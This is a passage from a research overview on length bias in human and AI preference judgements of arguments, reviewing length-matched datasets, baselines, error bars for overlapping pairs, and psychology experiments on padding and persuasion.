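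On the arguments for evolution, the two methods that track length most closely did badly, with 66% for the SVM and 60% for Wikipedia similarity. The models that depended less on length did much better, with 77% for the BLSTM, 80% for the Siamese BLSTM and 81% for the summed embeddings. Potash and colleagues don't give length's accuracy on this topic, but it was evidently a poor guide to the winner.

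Simpson and Gurevych partly tested how much embeddings contribute without length. They averaged the word vectors instead of adding them, which leaves only traces of length. One of their Gaussian-process models reached 71% with these averages alone, well above chance but 11 points below the model with summed embeddings. A gap would be expected if the sums benefited from length, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to length.

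The same Gaussian-process model scored 78% with linguistic features similar to the SVM's, and 79% with those features and embeddings together. Simpson and Gurevych read the 25 arguments that it most often misjudged with linguistic features but judged correctly with embeddings. Several made a logical point but had spelling or grammar mistakes, and the model had underrated them. In the opposite comparison, the model with embeddings had overrated 10 arguments with repeated exclamation marks and sentences in capitals. So the two kinds of input capture partly different aspects of convincingness.

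Summing word embeddings discards word order, so any information the sums add to length must come from which words an argument uses. The BLSTMs could use word order but had to learn how from only about a thousand arguments. BERT can also use word order and was pretrained on a large amount of other text, but it did barely better than the summed embeddings.

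## What changes when the two arguments are equally long?

If labellers on UKPConvArg1 mostly rewarded length, choosing the longer argument should no longer predict their preference when the two are about equally long. In 2019, two teams at IBM Research built datasets of length-matched pairs. Choosing the longer text was 53% accurate on one and 55% on the other, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of trained models fell much less.

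### Two datasets of matched pairs

Gleize and colleagues built IBM-EviConv from 1,884 sentences of evidence in Wikipedia articles, covering almost 70 debatable topics. They paired sentences on the same topic, with the longer sentence exceeding the shorter by at most 30%. Ten crowd workers saw each pair and chose the sentence they would rather use in a conversation if they could give only one. The researchers removed unreliable workers and kept only pairs on which at least 60% of the votes agreed, which left 5,697 of more than 8,000 pairs.

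One of these pairs is about same-sex marriage. In the first sentence, California's Supreme Court overturns the state's ban as unconstitutional, and in the second, a Senate candidate pledges to support a constitutional amendment against such marriages. The sentences are nearly equal in length, at 28 and 26 words, and workers preferred the one about the court ruling.

Toledo and colleagues collected new arguments from debate-club members and people attending IBM's events, using a form that accepted only 8 to 36 words. Other workers judged each argument alone, and its quality score was the share who would recommend it for a speech. Toledo and colleagues then paired arguments on the same side whose lengths in tokens differed by at most 20% and whose quality scores differed by at least 0.2. About 16 workers judged each of 14,000 pairs. The final dataset, IBM-ArgQ-9.1kPairs, contains the 9,100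 pairs on which at least 70% of the workers agreed.

Both teams ran the same kinds of method on UKPConvArg1 and on their own pairs:

| Team | Method | UKPConvArg1 | Matched pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gleize and colleagues | Length | 77% | 53% |
| | Gaussian process | 80% | 67% |
| | Their neural network | 81% | 73% |
| Toledo and colleagues | Length in tokens | 76% | 55% |
| | Gaussian process | 79% | 71% |
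| | BERT | 83% | 80% |

The best model's lead over length grew from 4 points to 20 in the first case and from 7 to 25 in the second. Models can therefore learn a good deal about which text people prefer without relying much on length. Both teams trained new models on the new pairs, so these results don't show that the models trained on UKPConvArg1 had learned the same things.

On IBM-EviConv, choosing the longer sentence did slightly worse than always choosing the one in the more common winning position, which scored 54%. In the other dataset, length still weakly predicted the preferred argument, with an AUC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy there was 55%, and ties may have lowered it, since two arguments of around 20 words often have the same number of tokens and the rule then can't choose between them.

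Gleize and colleagues looked for what their network might be using instead. In the pairs it got right, the winners more often contained words such as "found", "conducted" and "supreme", which suggest studies and court rulings. The losers more often contained "proposed", "support" and "vote". Their in-house experts also named the reliability of the source as an important reason for their choices. The network's 73% is better than it looks, because in a pilot the crowd and the experts chose the same sentence in only 84% of pairs, even excluding pairs on which either group was undecided.

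### Did matching cause the fall?

The new datasets differ from UKPConvArg1 in much more than length:

| | UKPConvArg1 | IBM-EviConv | IBM-ArgQ-9.1kPairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Posts on debate websites | Wikipedia | Written for the dataset |
| Type of text | Claims and evidence | Evidence only | Short arguments |
| Sides | Same | Same or opposite | Same |
| Length gap | No limit | Up to 30% | Up to 20% |
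| Judges per pair | 5 | 10 | About 16 |
| Main filters | Ties, uncertain labels and cycles removed | At least 60% agreement | At least 70% agreement, and a gap in quality scores |

Several of these differences could weaken the length cue even without matching arguments for length. Gleize and colleagues point out that UKPConvArg1 mixes bare claims with evidence, and that evidence usually takes more words. Length may have predicted preferences there partly because it separated the two types, which it can't do in a dataset of evidence alone. Wikipedia's editors also keep its prose fairly uniform, whereas a short debate post may be short because its author made no effort. Toledo and colleagues found malformed text, such as stray markup or "?!?!?!", in 38% of UKPConvArg1's arguments and in about 5% of their own.

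The agreement filters probably have the opposite effect, since removing pairs that divided the annotators should make the remaining pairs easier for a good method. This makes the lower scores on IBM-ArgQ-9.1kPairs more striking, because its pairs were also chosen as likely to have a clear winner.

Gleize and colleagues tested whether mixing sides made their pairs harder. They trained their network on same-side pairs, opposite-side pairs or a mixture, and tested each version on all three kinds. All nine combinations scored between 69% and 72%, so mixing sides probably doesn't explain the network's lower score. They didn't run a similar test for length.

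In a third IBM dataset, researchers limited the length of arguments but didn't match it. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, collected 30,497 arguments of 35 to 210 characters on 71 topics. Ten workers judged each argument individually rather than in pairs, again by answering whether they would recommend it for a speech, and the researchers turned the answers into a score between 0 and 1. Length had a correlation of .21 to .23 with these scores, depending on the measure, and the best version of BERT reached .48 to .53.

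Gretz and colleagues found a correlation of .2 between length and quality across thousands of arguments. That is weak but very unlikely to be chance, so they go too far in concluding that length is "not an indicator for quality". The correlation is about half the .425 found on UKPConvArg1 when all topics were pooled, so length was already a weaker cue in short, purpose-written arguments that had not been matched for length. Noise may explain part of the difference. When the researchers split the ten votes on each argument into two halves, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of only about .4, and noisy scores lower every method's correlation.

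Gleize and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of matching. They had workers label another 458 pairs of arguments whose lengths differed by more than 30%. The network, trained only on matched pairs, scored 69% on these pairs and 73% on the matched ones. With 458 pairs, chance can move a score by about 4 points either way, so the true drop could be close to zero. This supports their conclusion that a model trained on matched pairs also works on unmatched ones.

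We can't tell why length did so badly without knowing how it scored on the 458 pairs, which Gleize and colleagues don't report. A score near 77% would suggest that matching the pairs for length was the cause, while a score near 55% would point to the type of text. They write that 69% is higher than "all other baselines". If they ran those baselines on the 458 pairs, length scored below 69%, and length is a weaker cue in Wikipedia evidence than in debate posts even when the lengths differ. But they may only be comparing 69% with the scores on the matched pairs, where the best baseline reached 67%.

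A cleaner test would be to rescore every method on the existing UKPConvArg1 pairs whose lengths are within 20% or 30% of each other. The source, judges and filters would stay the same. Neither team reports doing this. Until someone does, the fall from 77% to the mid-50s is good evidence that length is a poor predictor on the new pairs, but weaker evidence that matching lengths alone caused the fall.

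### What matching throws away

Matching arguments by length excludes pairs in which the longer argument has more useful content, as well as pairs in which it only has more padding. Suppose one argument for opening a library on Sundays gives a single reason in 20 words, and another takes 60 words to give three reasons and an estimate of the cost. The longer one is more convincing because of its extra content, but a matched dataset leaves this pair out, so choosing the better argument here would not count towards a model's score.

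Gleize and colleagues deliberately left out pairs whose arguments differed much in length, to keep the amount of content from deciding the choice, as it often had in UKPConvArg1. Their dataset therefore measures which of two texts makes better use of about the same number of words. That is worth measuring, but it is a narrower question than which text is more persuasive.

Tight length limits also restrict what a model can learn. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on their arguments might not handle long ones correctly. A 36-word argument has little room for a counterargument and a reply, so good performance on this dataset doesn't show that a model can judge an essay.

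Matching for length changed one of the findings in *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (Elaraby, Litman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked nine language models to pick the better of two arguments and justify the choice. They started with pairs from IBM-ArgQ-9.1kPairs and built 1,534 more from the 30,000-argument dataset, again allowing at most a 20% difference in length. People then compared the justifications. The more persuasive ones more often criticised the rejected argument and more often brought in new information. Among justifications within 20% of each other in length, only the difference in criticism remained significant.

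They suggest that new information had seemed more important than it was because it tended to appear in longer justifications. That may be right, but new information takes words, so restricting length also restricts how much of it a justification can add. The restricted comparison also used fewer justifications, which makes a real difference harder to detect. A result that disappears after matching for length may have been an effect of length alone or a real effect that works through length.

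Sometimes length and quality are so closely tied that almost no pairs can be matched for length. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers compare documents that a language model had written for 30 legal tasks. The researchers used different prompts to produce intermediate, good and excellent versions, and the better version was longer in 99.3% of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues therefore reversed the lengths instead of matching them. They kept each excellent document and generated a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the excellent document by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new version was meant to have 1,500. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% before the change.

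To separate the two influences, Yang and colleagues assumed that quality adds an amount Q to the excellent document's chance of winning, and that length adds L before the reversal and subtracts L after it:

before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Half the difference between the two lines gives L = 0.133, and their average minus 0.5 gives Q = 0.070. With length balanced, the excellent document would win about 57% of the time, so about two thirds of its original advantage is associated with length.

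The interval around Q is wide, from 0.007 to 0.132. Yang and colleagues also warn that L isn't purely bias. A model asked for 1,500 words instead of 500 may add useful legal analysis, which would make the longer version better. Reversing the lengths keeps pairs that matching would discard, but it may change more than the length.

The original data also suggest that matching lengths loosely may not be enough. Lawyers chose the better document in 64% of pairs with the smallest length gaps and 66% of those with the largest, with no clear trend in between. Which document was longer may have influenced them more than how much longer it was. If so, allowing a 20% or 30% difference in length would leave some of the bias in place.

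Matching arguments on length also doesn't remove other superficial cues. Toledo and colleagues found that their BERT model often failed when a persuasive argument was badly written. In one pair about banning fossil fuels, workers preferred an argument with several misspellings, while the model chose the more cleanly written one.

### How to check a preference benchmark

The easiest check is to run the length baseline, which picks the longer text, on the same test pairs as the models and report its accuracy alongside theirs. Researchers should also state whether they counted characters or tokens and how they handled ties. If the baseline scores well below 50%, labellers favour shorter texts, and the models should instead be compared with a baseline that picks the shorter one.

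Overall accuracy doesn't show how far a model depends on length, so researchers should also report accuracy separately for pairs that the longer text won and pairs that the shorter text won. Here are two invented models on a benchmark where the longer text wins 77.3% of pairs, as it does on UKPConvArg1:

| | Longer text won | Shorter text won | All pairs | Equal average of the two groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
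| Length baseline | 100% | 0% | 77.3% | 50% |
| Model A | 95% | 20% | 78.0% | 57.5% |
| Model B | 82% | 64% | 77.9% | 73% |

The overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the pairs:

Model A: 0.773 × 95% + 0.227 × 20% = 78.0%

Model B: 0.773 × 82% + 0.227 × 64% = 77.9%

Model A scores 0.1 points higher than Model B overall, but it chooses the longer text in 92% of pairs and is usually wrong when labellers preferred the shorter one. Model B chooses the longer text in 72% of pairs, slightly less often than the labellers did. If we give equal weight to pairs won by the longer text and pairs won by the shorter text, as if each won half the time, Model B leads by 15.5 points.

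Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, found a real case much like Model A. They tested AI judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of pairs. It agreed with them on 85.3% of the pairs where they had preferred the more informative answer, meaning the one with more explanation, facts or context, but on only 26.3% of the pairs where they hadn't. When the researchers balanced the two groups, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%. Withholding the image lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by only one point, so the benchmark's headline score showed very little about whether GPT-4o had used the image.

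Zou and colleagues define length bias in the same way, as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer won minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one won. GPT-4o's bias was 32.9 points. In the invented example, the bias is 75 points for Model A, 18 for Model B and 100 for the length baseline.

Even a perfect judge can show a gap above zero, however, because some labels are wrong. Suppose the longer text really is better in 80% of pairs, and labellers make random mistakes on 5% of all pairs. The shorter text then wins in 23% of pairs, 19% correctly and 4% by mistake. A perfect judge would agree with only 83% of the labels that favour the shorter text, but with 99% of those that favour the longer one. Its measured length bias would be 16 points even though it doesn't favour length. Label noise might therefore explain most of Model B's 18 points, but it could not explain most of Model A's 75.

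Testing the models on a length-matched subset gives separate evidence of what they do when length can't help them. Researchers shouldn't retrain the models first, because the aim is to evaluate the existing ones. They should run the length baseline on the subset too, since it may still beat chance if the lengths differ slightly. It is also useful to measure how well people agree on the subset. If people find equally long texts hard to separate, a model's lower score there may have little to do with length.

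There will often be few pairs of similar length. If arguments were spread evenly between 10 and 110 words, only about a fifth of random pairs would be within 20% of each other in length. Matching pairs by length also leaves their other differences uncontrolled. When Zou and colleagues limited their benchmark to answers of similar length, GPT-4o's gap between the informative and less informative groups fell from 59.0 points to 44.6, so about three quarters of it remained.

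### Error bars when pairs share arguments

All of these checks compare percentages, so it matters how precise the percentages are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 77.3% on 11,650 pairs, this gives a standard error of 0.39 points, or a 95% interval of about 0.8 points either way. But the pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 1,052 arguments, each appearing in about 22 pairs on average. In a topic with 30 arguments and all 435 possible pairs, every pair shares an argument with 56 others. If the longest argument loses to all 29 others, that one argument causes 29 errors for the length baseline.

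Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, worked out how to allow for this in data about pairs of countries or people. For an accuracy, their formula reduces to:

SE² = (1 / n²) × (Σ eᵢ² + Σ eᵢeⱼ)

Here eᵢ is 1 − p if the method got pair i right and −p if it got it wrong. The first sum covers every pair and by itself gives the usual standard error. The second sum covers every two different pairs that share an argument, counted in both orders, and is large when errors cluster around particular arguments. If the length baseline scores 77.3% on the topic with the rant, the first sum is about 76, and the 29 errors alone add 29 × 28 × 0.773², or about 485, to the second.

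In simulations by Aronow and colleagues, standard errors that ignored the overlap between pairs were far too small. Their own formula was reliable once the data included about 50 to 100 separate individuals, regardless of how many pairs they formed.

UKPConvArg1 allows a simpler correction. Both arguments in a pair are always on the same topic, so each topic can count as a single observation. Potash and colleagues list the SVM's accuracy on each of the 32 topics, and the spread of those figures implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.38 from the usual formula. The corrected interval is therefore roughly 2.2 points either way, about three times as wide as the usual one. Miller found a similar ratio on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage.

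Comparing two methods on the same pairs can recover much of the lost precision. Miller recommends subtracting one method's result from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences. Equivalently:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two methods' results. Across topics, the SVM and length have a correlation of .964. If length's accuracy varies between topics about as much as the SVM's, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points, compared with 1.6 if the two were unrelated. By this rough calculation, the SVM's lead of 0.8 points over length is small but probably not chance.

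Researchers building a new test set can avoid the problem by using each argument only once, as Elaraby and colleagues did for their 1,534 pairs. That takes two new arguments for every pair. Comparing every argument with every other produces many more pairs from the same arguments, but they add much less information than the same number of pairs with no arguments in common.

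## Why do labellers choose the longer text?

Longer texts tend to win preference judgements, but the win rate doesn't reveal what labellers are responding to. There are at least four plausible explanations:

- A longer text often contains more reasons, facts and examples.
- Length may suggest that the author made an effort or knows the subject.
- Length is visible at a glance, so choosing by length saves labellers from reading closely.
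- The instructions may steer labellers towards longer texts, for instance by requiring a written reason, which "it has more detail" easily supplies.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and a length baseline's accuracy can't distinguish between them. Suppose careful readers pick the longer argument 60% of the time because it often contains more information, while people who only glance at the pair always pick it. If 43% of choices come from glances, the longer argument is chosen 77% of the time (0.57 × 60% + 0.43 × 100%). The baseline would be just as accurate if everybody read carefully and found the longer argument more convincing in 77% of pairs.

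### The reasons labellers give

Workers on UKPConvArg1 explained their choices in 30 to 140 characters. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *What makes a convincing argument?*, split these reasons into about 70,000 short units, each making a point about one of the arguments. They selected 26,000 units, favouring those from the most reliable workers, and had 776 other workers sort them by answering a series of questions. After cleaning, the data contained 17 kinds of reason and covered 9,111 pairs of arguments.

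One of these pairs is again about compulsory physical education. The misspelt argument about deaths from inactivity, which beat a weaker argument earlier, this time loses to a 74-word argument more than twice its length. One worker explained that the longer argument "gives more reasons and goes into detail". Another objected to the spelling "cuhz" in the shorter one and admitted they had stopped reading there.

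Wachsmuth and colleagues show how far the most common label, for a winner with more details, facts or examples, outnumbered the others among the 736 pairs that they compared with expert ratings. A pair can have several labels:

| Workers' reason | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| The winner has more details, facts or examples, or better reasoning | 536 |
| The loser has no credible evidence or facts | 115 |
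| The winner is clear or well written | 86 |
| The winner is objective or discusses other views | 79 |
| The winner is more credible or confident | 68 |
| The loser is only an opinion or a rant | 64 |
| The loser has language problems, or uses humour or sarcasm | 55 |
| The loser is weak or vague | 50 |

The other nine labels each apply to fewer than 40 pairs. Workers mentioned more detail or better reasoning in 73% of the pairs, which seems to support the idea that longer arguments win because they contain more.

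However, the top label covers both the amount and the quality of content. "A1 has more examples" and "A1 reasons better" both fall under it, so 536 is an upper limit on the number of pairs in which workers cited the amount. The label is also relative, so a weak argument can receive it for having more detail than a weaker one. On a scale from 1 to 3, experts gave arguments with this label an average of 1.57 for overall quality, compared with 1.79 for arguments that workers called well thought through and 1.55 for those that workers marked down for lacking credible evidence.

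The cleaning also makes it hard to tell how often detailed arguments lose. Habernal and Gurevych removed 2,455 units that praised the losing argument or criticised the winner. Some of these were probably errors, since software had matched each unit to an argument. But a worker who chose A1 might sensibly write that A1 is more logical while A2 has more detail, and the cleaning would discard the remark about detail.

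An accurate description of a pair may not explain the worker's choice. To check the labels, Habernal and Gurevych showed new workers some of the original pairs, each with its real set of labels and a partly randomised set. On the 235 pairs with a clear enough verdict, the workers picked the real set 82% of the time, so the labels fit the arguments fairly well. But a worker who picked the longer argument at a glance would still have to write a reason, and "more detail" would often be true.

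### A randomised trial of padding

To test whether length itself affects judgements, researchers need to change a text's length without improving its content. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues did this in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), a trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked researchers to rate reviews that other researchers had written of papers submitted to the conference. Scoring a review is more like marking an essay than choosing between two arguments, but the same question about length applies.

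Goldberg and colleagues padded one review of each of ten papers by hand. They repeated the review form's headings as introductory sentences, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out answers to the multiple-choice questions, and pasted in the paper's abstract. This increased the average length from 268 to 755 words. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to score either the original or the padded version of one review. The evaluators worked in areas close to the paper's topic and hadn't seen the original reviews before. They knew they were in a study but not that it concerned length.

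The padded reviews scored higher on every question. The overall score used a 7-point scale and the other questions used 5-point scales:

| Question | Gain from padding | Chance that the padded version scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 | 0.59 |
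| Shows an understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 |

To calculate the last column, the researchers compared every score for a padded review with every score for its original, and counted a tie as half a win. Suppose two people give the padded version 5 and 4, and two others give the original 4 and 3. The padded version wins three of the four comparisons and ties one, so the result is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. If padding made no difference, the expected result would be 0.5.

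Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 64% chance of winning corresponds to a score lead of ln(0.64 / 0.36) = 0.58. If direct choices followed the same odds, padding could give a review that should lose 64% of the time an even chance against its rival. This effect is substantial, but other irrelevant influences can be larger. In a separate analysis, Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews recommending acceptance of their paper 1.41 points higher than comparable reviews recommending rejection.

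Senior evaluators may be somewhat less affected by padding, but the trial was too small to tell. Padding raised the overall score by 0.39 points among the 124 evaluators who had served as meta-reviewers, a senior role overseeing the reviews of many papers, and by 0.58 points among the 334 ordinary reviewers. The chance of the padded version scoring higher was 0.61 for the senior group (95% interval 0.52 to 0.71) and 0.65 for the others.

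If the padding was useless, extra content can't fully explain why people favour longer texts. The coverage result is the weakest evidence for this. A padded review repeated the form's headings and spelled out its ratings in words, so an evaluator could fairly conclude that it covered more of the required aspects. Pasting in the abstract might also make a reviewer seem to understand the paper better. The higher support scores are harder to justify, since the padding added no evidence for any of the review's criticisms.

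That result also shows why labellers' stated reasons can mislead. An evaluator who read a padded review could sincerely praise it for supporting its judgements well, even though the original supported them just as well.

The trial is limited as evidence about preference judgements. It used only ten reviews, all the evaluators had volunteered, and their scores had no consequences. The padding was extreme, nearly tripling the average length. Nobody saw the two versions side by side, which might have made the padding easier to recognise but might also have drawn more attention to the difference in length. Tripathi and colleagues found that wordier answers swayed AI judges more in direct comparisons, but people may behave differently.

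### Length as a shortcut

Psychologists have studied length as one of many cues that people use when they don't examine an argument closely. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguished systematic processing, in which people assess whether a message's arguments support its conclusion, from heuristic processing, in which they rely on a simple rule, such as trusting experts. Using a simple rule takes less effort but makes mistakes more likely, so we would expect people to do it mainly when little depends on their judgement.

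In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) suggest that if strong messages usually contain longer and more detailed arguments, people may learn the rule that "length implies strength". People can then apply this rule even when the extra words add nothing.

The working conditions for UKPConvArg1 would have encouraged shortcuts such as choosing the longer text. About two thirds of the workers had no position on the topic, according to Habernal and Gurevych. Even if the whole budget had gone on the roughly 85,000 judgements, workers would have earned less than 7 cents each time they read two arguments and wrote a reason. But they had some incentive to be careful, because the researchers read the reasons and rejected 1,161 submissions for faults such as copied text or obvious nonsense.

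Experiments on persuasion give mixed support to the shortcut explanation. The best-known result comes from a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, which *“Top 10” reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) describes. Students read either three strong arguments or nine specious ones for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Some believed the exams would start the following year, and others in ten years. The students who expected exams soon found the three strong arguments more persuasive, while the others, who had nothing at stake, were persuaded more by the nine specious ones, as they would be if they were going by the number of arguments.

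Chaiken had found a different pattern four years earlier. Students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a position, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Six arguments changed opinions more than two did among students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session. Among those who expected to discuss something else, the number of arguments made no significant difference. They responded instead to whether the administrator had spoken warmly or rudely about undergraduates.

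These results may be compatible. Chaiken drew the shorter message's two arguments at random from the longer message's six, so the longer message contained more arguments of similar quality. Careful readers had good reason to find it more persuasive, while careless readers had an easier cue in the administrator's likability. The workers on UKPConvArg1 saw only the debate question, the side and the two arguments, so they couldn't use the author's manner in an interview as a cue. Length may matter more when few other easy cues are available.

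Not every experiment finds an effect. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments with three, all of moderate quality, and made the issue important to some students by letting them vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect, either alone or in combination with the issue's importance. One suggested reason is that mentioning an exam made all the students read diligently.

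Wood and colleagues came closer to changing length alone. They gave 120 students either a long or a short version of an interview containing three arguments against environmental preservation. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83, but both made essentially the same points, and students in a pretest rated them as similarly strong. The researchers had previously measured how much each student could recall about the topic by asking for relevant facts and for things the student had done.

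Among the third of students who recalled least, the long version moved opinions about 1.5 points further towards the author's position on a 15-point scale. The difference was only 0.2 points for the middle third and 0.1 for the third who recalled most. This fits the idea that people use length when they know too little to evaluate the content. However, the effect didn't differ statistically significantly between the three groups, so the experiment is only weak evidence that knowledge makes readers less influenced by length.

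The students also rated how strong, convincing, fair and carefully thought out the arguments were, and length had no significant effect on the combined rating. A preference judgement on UKPConvArg1 is more like this rating than like a change of opinion. The experiment therefore shows that length can persuade some readers, but not that it makes them judge an argument better.

The NeurIPS trial is also some evidence against a simple version of the shortcut explanation, because its evaluators were knowledgeable and could consult the paper. But knowing a field doesn't guarantee careful reading, especially when scores have no consequences. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that evaluators might put in more effort if their scores had consequences.

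### Does length suggest effort or expertise?

A reader may take a long text as a sign that its author worked hard or knows a lot, and then trust the argument more. Wood and colleagues found some evidence that readers infer knowledge from length. Students rated the speaker's expertise at about 10.0 on the 15-point scale after reading the long version and about 9.1 after reading the short one, a difference that was only just significant (p = .05).

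The ratings of the speaker don't fit the idea that length persuaded students by making them see the speaker as an expert. Students who recalled the most about the topic rated the speaker about 10.4 for the long version and 8.2 for the short one, yet length hardly affected their opinions. Length did persuade the students who recalled the least, but they rated the speaker about the same for both versions (about 9.5 for the long and 9.6 for the short). This pattern could be chance, because each group had only about 40 students and the difference between groups in these ratings wasn't significant.

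Another hint is that evaluators thought the people who wrote the padded peer reviews understood the papers better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports a similar effect. Longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Being confident in one answer is different from choosing between two, but greater confidence in the longer answer could easily affect that choice.

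Labellers rarely mention anything like effort or expertise. Of the 736 pairs that Wachsmuth and colleagues examined, 68 are labelled as having a more credible or confident argument and 39 as having one that is smart or well thought through. This is only weak evidence against the explanation that labellers infer effort or expertise from length, because people may not notice such an inference or may describe it as "more detail". None of these studies measured how much effort readers thought the author had made. Effort and expertise also don't always go together, since an expert may write a short answer quickly and a novice may labour over a long one.

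### How the question affects the choice

In the NeurIPS trial, the effect of padding depended on the question. The same evaluators, scoring the same reviews, gave padded versions an extra 0.83 points for coverage but only 0.25 for understanding. Evaluators therefore probably favour length more when judging completeness than when judging comprehension. In preference judgements, labellers might likewise favour the longer text more when asked which answer is more thorough than when asked which is clearer.

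Workers labelling UKPConvArg1 were told to be objective and to ignore whether the proposition was true. These instructions make sense for studying convincingness, but they also discourage workers from using their own view of the issue, which may leave them relying more on visible features of the text, such as the number of reasons. Workers also had to explain their choices, which may have pushed them towards the argument whose advantages were easiest to list, or may have made them read more carefully.

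Length was a weaker cue in IBM's dataset of 30,497 arguments than in UKPConvArg1. Different instructions may partly explain this, since IBM asked its workers whether they would recommend an argument for a speech. But the datasets differed in other ways too, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

People may also judge one text more convincing but be more convinced by another. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either a US National Institutes of Health list of ten reasons to quit smoking or only its two strongest reasons. Those who read two reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 on a 7-point scale, while those who read all ten rated it at 3.90. In a similar experiment with 107 students, intention to vote averaged 6.25 after three strong reasons and 5.54 after ten mixed ones.

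Weaver and colleagues suggest that this happens because readers average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up. If two strong reasons are worth 9 points each and eight weaker ones are worth 5 each, the two strong reasons alone total 18 points and average 9, while all ten total 58 but average 5.8. A reader who averages will find the short list more persuasive, even though the long list includes the same two strong reasons.

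The researchers showed both versions of the smoking campaign to 34 other people and asked them to imagine that their job was to persuade smokers to quit. 88% recommended the longer, ten-reason version, although it had persuaded smokers less.

Like these imaginary campaigners, a labeller judging convincingness compares two texts without needing to be persuaded by either. Labellers may therefore prefer longer arguments partly because they believe more reasons persuade people better. This hasn't been shown for debate arguments, and the smoking experiment was small. The effect also seems to vary between readers. In a third experiment, on reasons to exercise, people who enjoy thinking responded better to three strong reasons than to ten mixed ones, while others showed no clear difference.

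People also seem to favour length without a side-by-side comparison, since each evaluator at NeurIPS saw only one version of a review. The padding in those reviews mostly repeated what was already there, whereas the health campaigns added weaker reasons. A weak new reason may lower a reader's average impression in a way that repetition doesn't.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

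The explanations predict different results if researchers change one part of the labelling task at a time:

| Explanation | Possible experiment on argument pairs | Expected result if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More content | Pad the shorter argument until it is the longer one | It wins no more often than before |
| Apparent effort | Tell labellers that both authors spent the same time writing | The longer argument wins less often |
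| Saved attention | Have labellers summarise both arguments before choosing | The longer argument wins less often |
| Task instructions | Randomly assign labellers different questions about the same pairs | The longer argument's win rate depends on the question |

The NeurIPS trial resembles the padding experiment, but its evaluators scored peer reviews instead of choosing between arguments. It also provides some evidence about instructions because it asked different questions, although every evaluator answered all of them, so one answer may have influenced another. The studies of persuasion test attention less directly, by varying how much readers care or comparing readers who know different amounts. None of the studies described here manipulated apparent effort.

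Some of these changes could have more than one effect. Writing a summary makes labellers read closely, but it may also make them notice that a longer argument contains more points, which could raise its win rate. Researchers could avoid this by using pairs in which one argument is a padded version of the other. If labellers often chose the padded version when judging quickly but not after summarising both, the wish to save attention would be a good explanation for their preference. If they still chose it after summarising, inattention would be a less likely cause.

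## Is length a false cue or a sign of quality?

A longer argument may win because it gives more reasons, which may make it more convincing. It may also win because its author was careful, since a careful author may write more and also spell better and stay on topic. Lastly, a labeller may favour the longer text whatever it contains, and only this direct effect would make length a false cue.

### Correlation, padding and added content

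Here is an invented example. Careless authors write one reason in 20 words, and careful authors write three reasons in 60 words. Labellers choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these scores:

score = 0.4 × reasons + 0.01 × words + 0.6 if the author is careful

A careless author's argument scores 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and a careful author's scores 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.4. The longer text's advantage depends on how it came to be longer:

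| What is measured | Longer text | Shorter text | Lead | Longer text wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation in the data | Careful author's argument | Careless author's argument | 1.8 | 86% |
| Effect of added content | Careless author's argument plus two reasons in 40 words | Careless author's argument | 1.2 | 77% |
| Effect of padding | Careless author's argument plus 40 words of padding | Careless author's argument | 0.4 | 60% |

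A dataset of these authors' arguments would show only the 86%. Someone who attributed the whole lead to length would divide 1.8 by the 40 extra words and conclude that each word adds 0.045, which is 4.5 times its real effect. Subtracting 0.045 per word would give the two arguments equal scores, even though one has two more reasons and a more careful author.

Length-matched pairs wouldn't solve the problem. In this example, two 60-word arguments always have three reasons each, so comparing them can't show whether the number of reasons matters. The NeurIPS trial, which used padded peer reviews, comes closer to measuring the effect of length itself.

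*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests five AI judges on both padding and content. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other with no new facts. In another 25, one answer was complete and the other was cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that went by length alone would choose the longer answer in both sets, while one that went by quality would do so only in the second.

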